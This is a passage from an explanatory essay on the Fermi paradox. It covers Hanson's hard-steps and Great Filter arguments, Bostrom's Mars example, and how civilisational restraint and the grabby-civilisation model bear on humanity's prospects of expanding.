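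The hard steps are the most disputed part. Hanson explained in 1998 how the Earth's history might reveal their number. If you had an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks took 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, you would almost always fail. When you did succeed, the three hardest locks would take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with about 0.24 hours left over. Hard steps therefore look evenly spaced in hindsight, however hard each one was.

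The evidence for such spacing is inconclusive. The 1.1 billion years that the Earth has left for complex life suggest about four hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest about twelve. Hanson himself noted that complex cells appear in the fossil record around the time oxygen built up in the air. In 2025, Mills and colleagues argued that there may be no hard steps, and that the timing of our evolution depended on when the Earth's environment became suitable for each stage.

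If this criticism is right, humanity may not be unusually early, and the grabby model loses its main support. Kipping cites it as a reason to prefer a model without hard steps. The calculations of how quickly expansions fill the universe would still hold.

### The Great Filter

Hanson's 1998 essay asks what the absence means for our own future. It lists nine steps from dead matter to a visibly expanding civilisation:

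1. a suitable star system;
2. a molecule that reproduces;
3. simple cells;
4. complex cells;
5. sexual reproduction;
6. many-celled life;
7. animals that have large brains and use tools;
8. our present stage;
9. an expansion that colonises the surroundings.

No civilisation among the billion trillion stars in the observable universe seems to have completed every step from lifeless matter to large-scale colonisation, so at least one step must be very unlikely. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If the filter lies in our past, we have been lucky and may have a long future. If it lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation that gets as far as we have. Our prospects are therefore worse the easier the earlier steps were, because the filter is then more likely to lie ahead.

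The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2008 that finding life on Mars would be bad news. If life had begun independently on two planets in one system, its origin could hardly be the filter. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 25 per cent chance that it is a later step in evolution, a 10 per cent chance that it is future extinction and a 15 per cent chance that it is future restraint. Finding independent life on Mars would rule out the first possibility and double the probability of each of the others, so the probability of future extinction would rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

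Restraint changes what both arguments imply. A filter ahead of us could leave civilisations alive if they simply choose not to expand. In the example, life on Mars would raise the chance of a filter ahead from 25 to 50 per cent, but only 20 of those percentage points would represent extinction. If we learned that restraint was nearly universal, that alone would explain the silence. The silence would then be no reason to fear extinction, and life on Mars would make little difference to our prospects.

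Hanson thinks that even people who prefer a quiet future should worry. For restraint to act as the filter, the chance that any of our descendants ever leaves to colonise space would have to be less than about one in a million. He doubts that this is compatible with their "living long enough or free enough". A ban enforced for millions of years would fit his description, and many people would not welcome it. It would be much less troubling if civilisations stayed home because there was nothing worth fetching.

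Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us. When evidence lowers a product of several factors, most of the reduction falls on the most uncertain factor, which for them is the origin of life. The absence of settlers cuts their median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of about 10³⁷, but it hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last. They assumed that between 1 and 100 per cent of civilisations become detectable, and they add that their conclusion could change if this share were also extremely uncertain. A common cause of restraint could push the share far below 1 per cent, so taking restraint seriously weakens their case that the filter is behind us.

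Olson and Ord reach a gloomier result, because self-indication favours whatever lets many civilisations reach our stage without expanding. It lowers both the chance that a civilisation survives and the chance that it then chooses to expand, so extinction becomes more probable as well as restraint. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that self-indication, combined with the silence, points to a filter ahead of us. Olson and Ord use much the same evidence as Sandberg and colleagues, and disagree with them mainly because they assume self-indication.

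Kipping finds it hard to believe that the filter lies either in our past or in our future. Life began early on Earth, which suggests that it starts easily, although selection effects make this weak evidence. A future filter would have to stop almost every civilisation, and some are presumably wiser than ours.

### Whether restraint elsewhere would predict ours

If other civilisations stay at home because of something we share with them, we should expect to do the same. A physical obstacle or a cost that no technology can bring down would apply to us too. We could infer much less about our own future from restraint that comes from another species' biology or politics. If machine guards stop anybody from leaving, we should expect our attempts to expand to fail, but we couldn't infer that we will choose to stay.

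We can use the worked comparison to estimate this effect roughly. Suppose that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of expanding if a shared cause restrains all other civilisations, and a 50 per cent chance otherwise. If we keep the original priors and take Fact A at face value, the absence lowers the chance that we will expand from 45 to 38 per cent. With priors of 10 per cent for rarity and 30 per cent for restraint, it lowers the chance from 35 to 14 per cent. The absence is some evidence that we will not expand, but its strength depends on the prior for a shared cause.

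The grabby model gives a harsher estimate. Hanson and colleagues use R for the number of quiet civilisations for each grabby one, so a typical civilisation's chance of becoming grabby is 1/R. With six hard steps and expansion close to the speed of light, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if R is above 10,000. If quiet civilisations last a million years, R must be above ten million for us to expect one to be active there now. Expecting any neighbours in the Galaxy, past or present, therefore means giving humanity, if it is typical, less than a one in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. A Twitter poll by one of the researchers put R for humanity at about 2.5, which would make it very unlikely that we have ever had any neighbours.

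The estimate need not apply to us if we know something that sets us apart from a typical civilisation, but we don't yet know of anything because we have never observed another one. Progress with spacecraft could provide a partial test. Reasoning from self-indication, Olson and Ord predict that projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims for a fifth of the speed of light, will meet unexpected difficulties. If fast travel proves easy, their reasons for expecting few civilisations to expand become weaker.

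Starting an expansion ourselves would be stronger evidence. If q is the chance that a civilisation expands, seeing one expand multiplies the probability of each value of q by q. This cancels the 1/q from self-indication. But the evidence would come too late to help us decide whether to expand.
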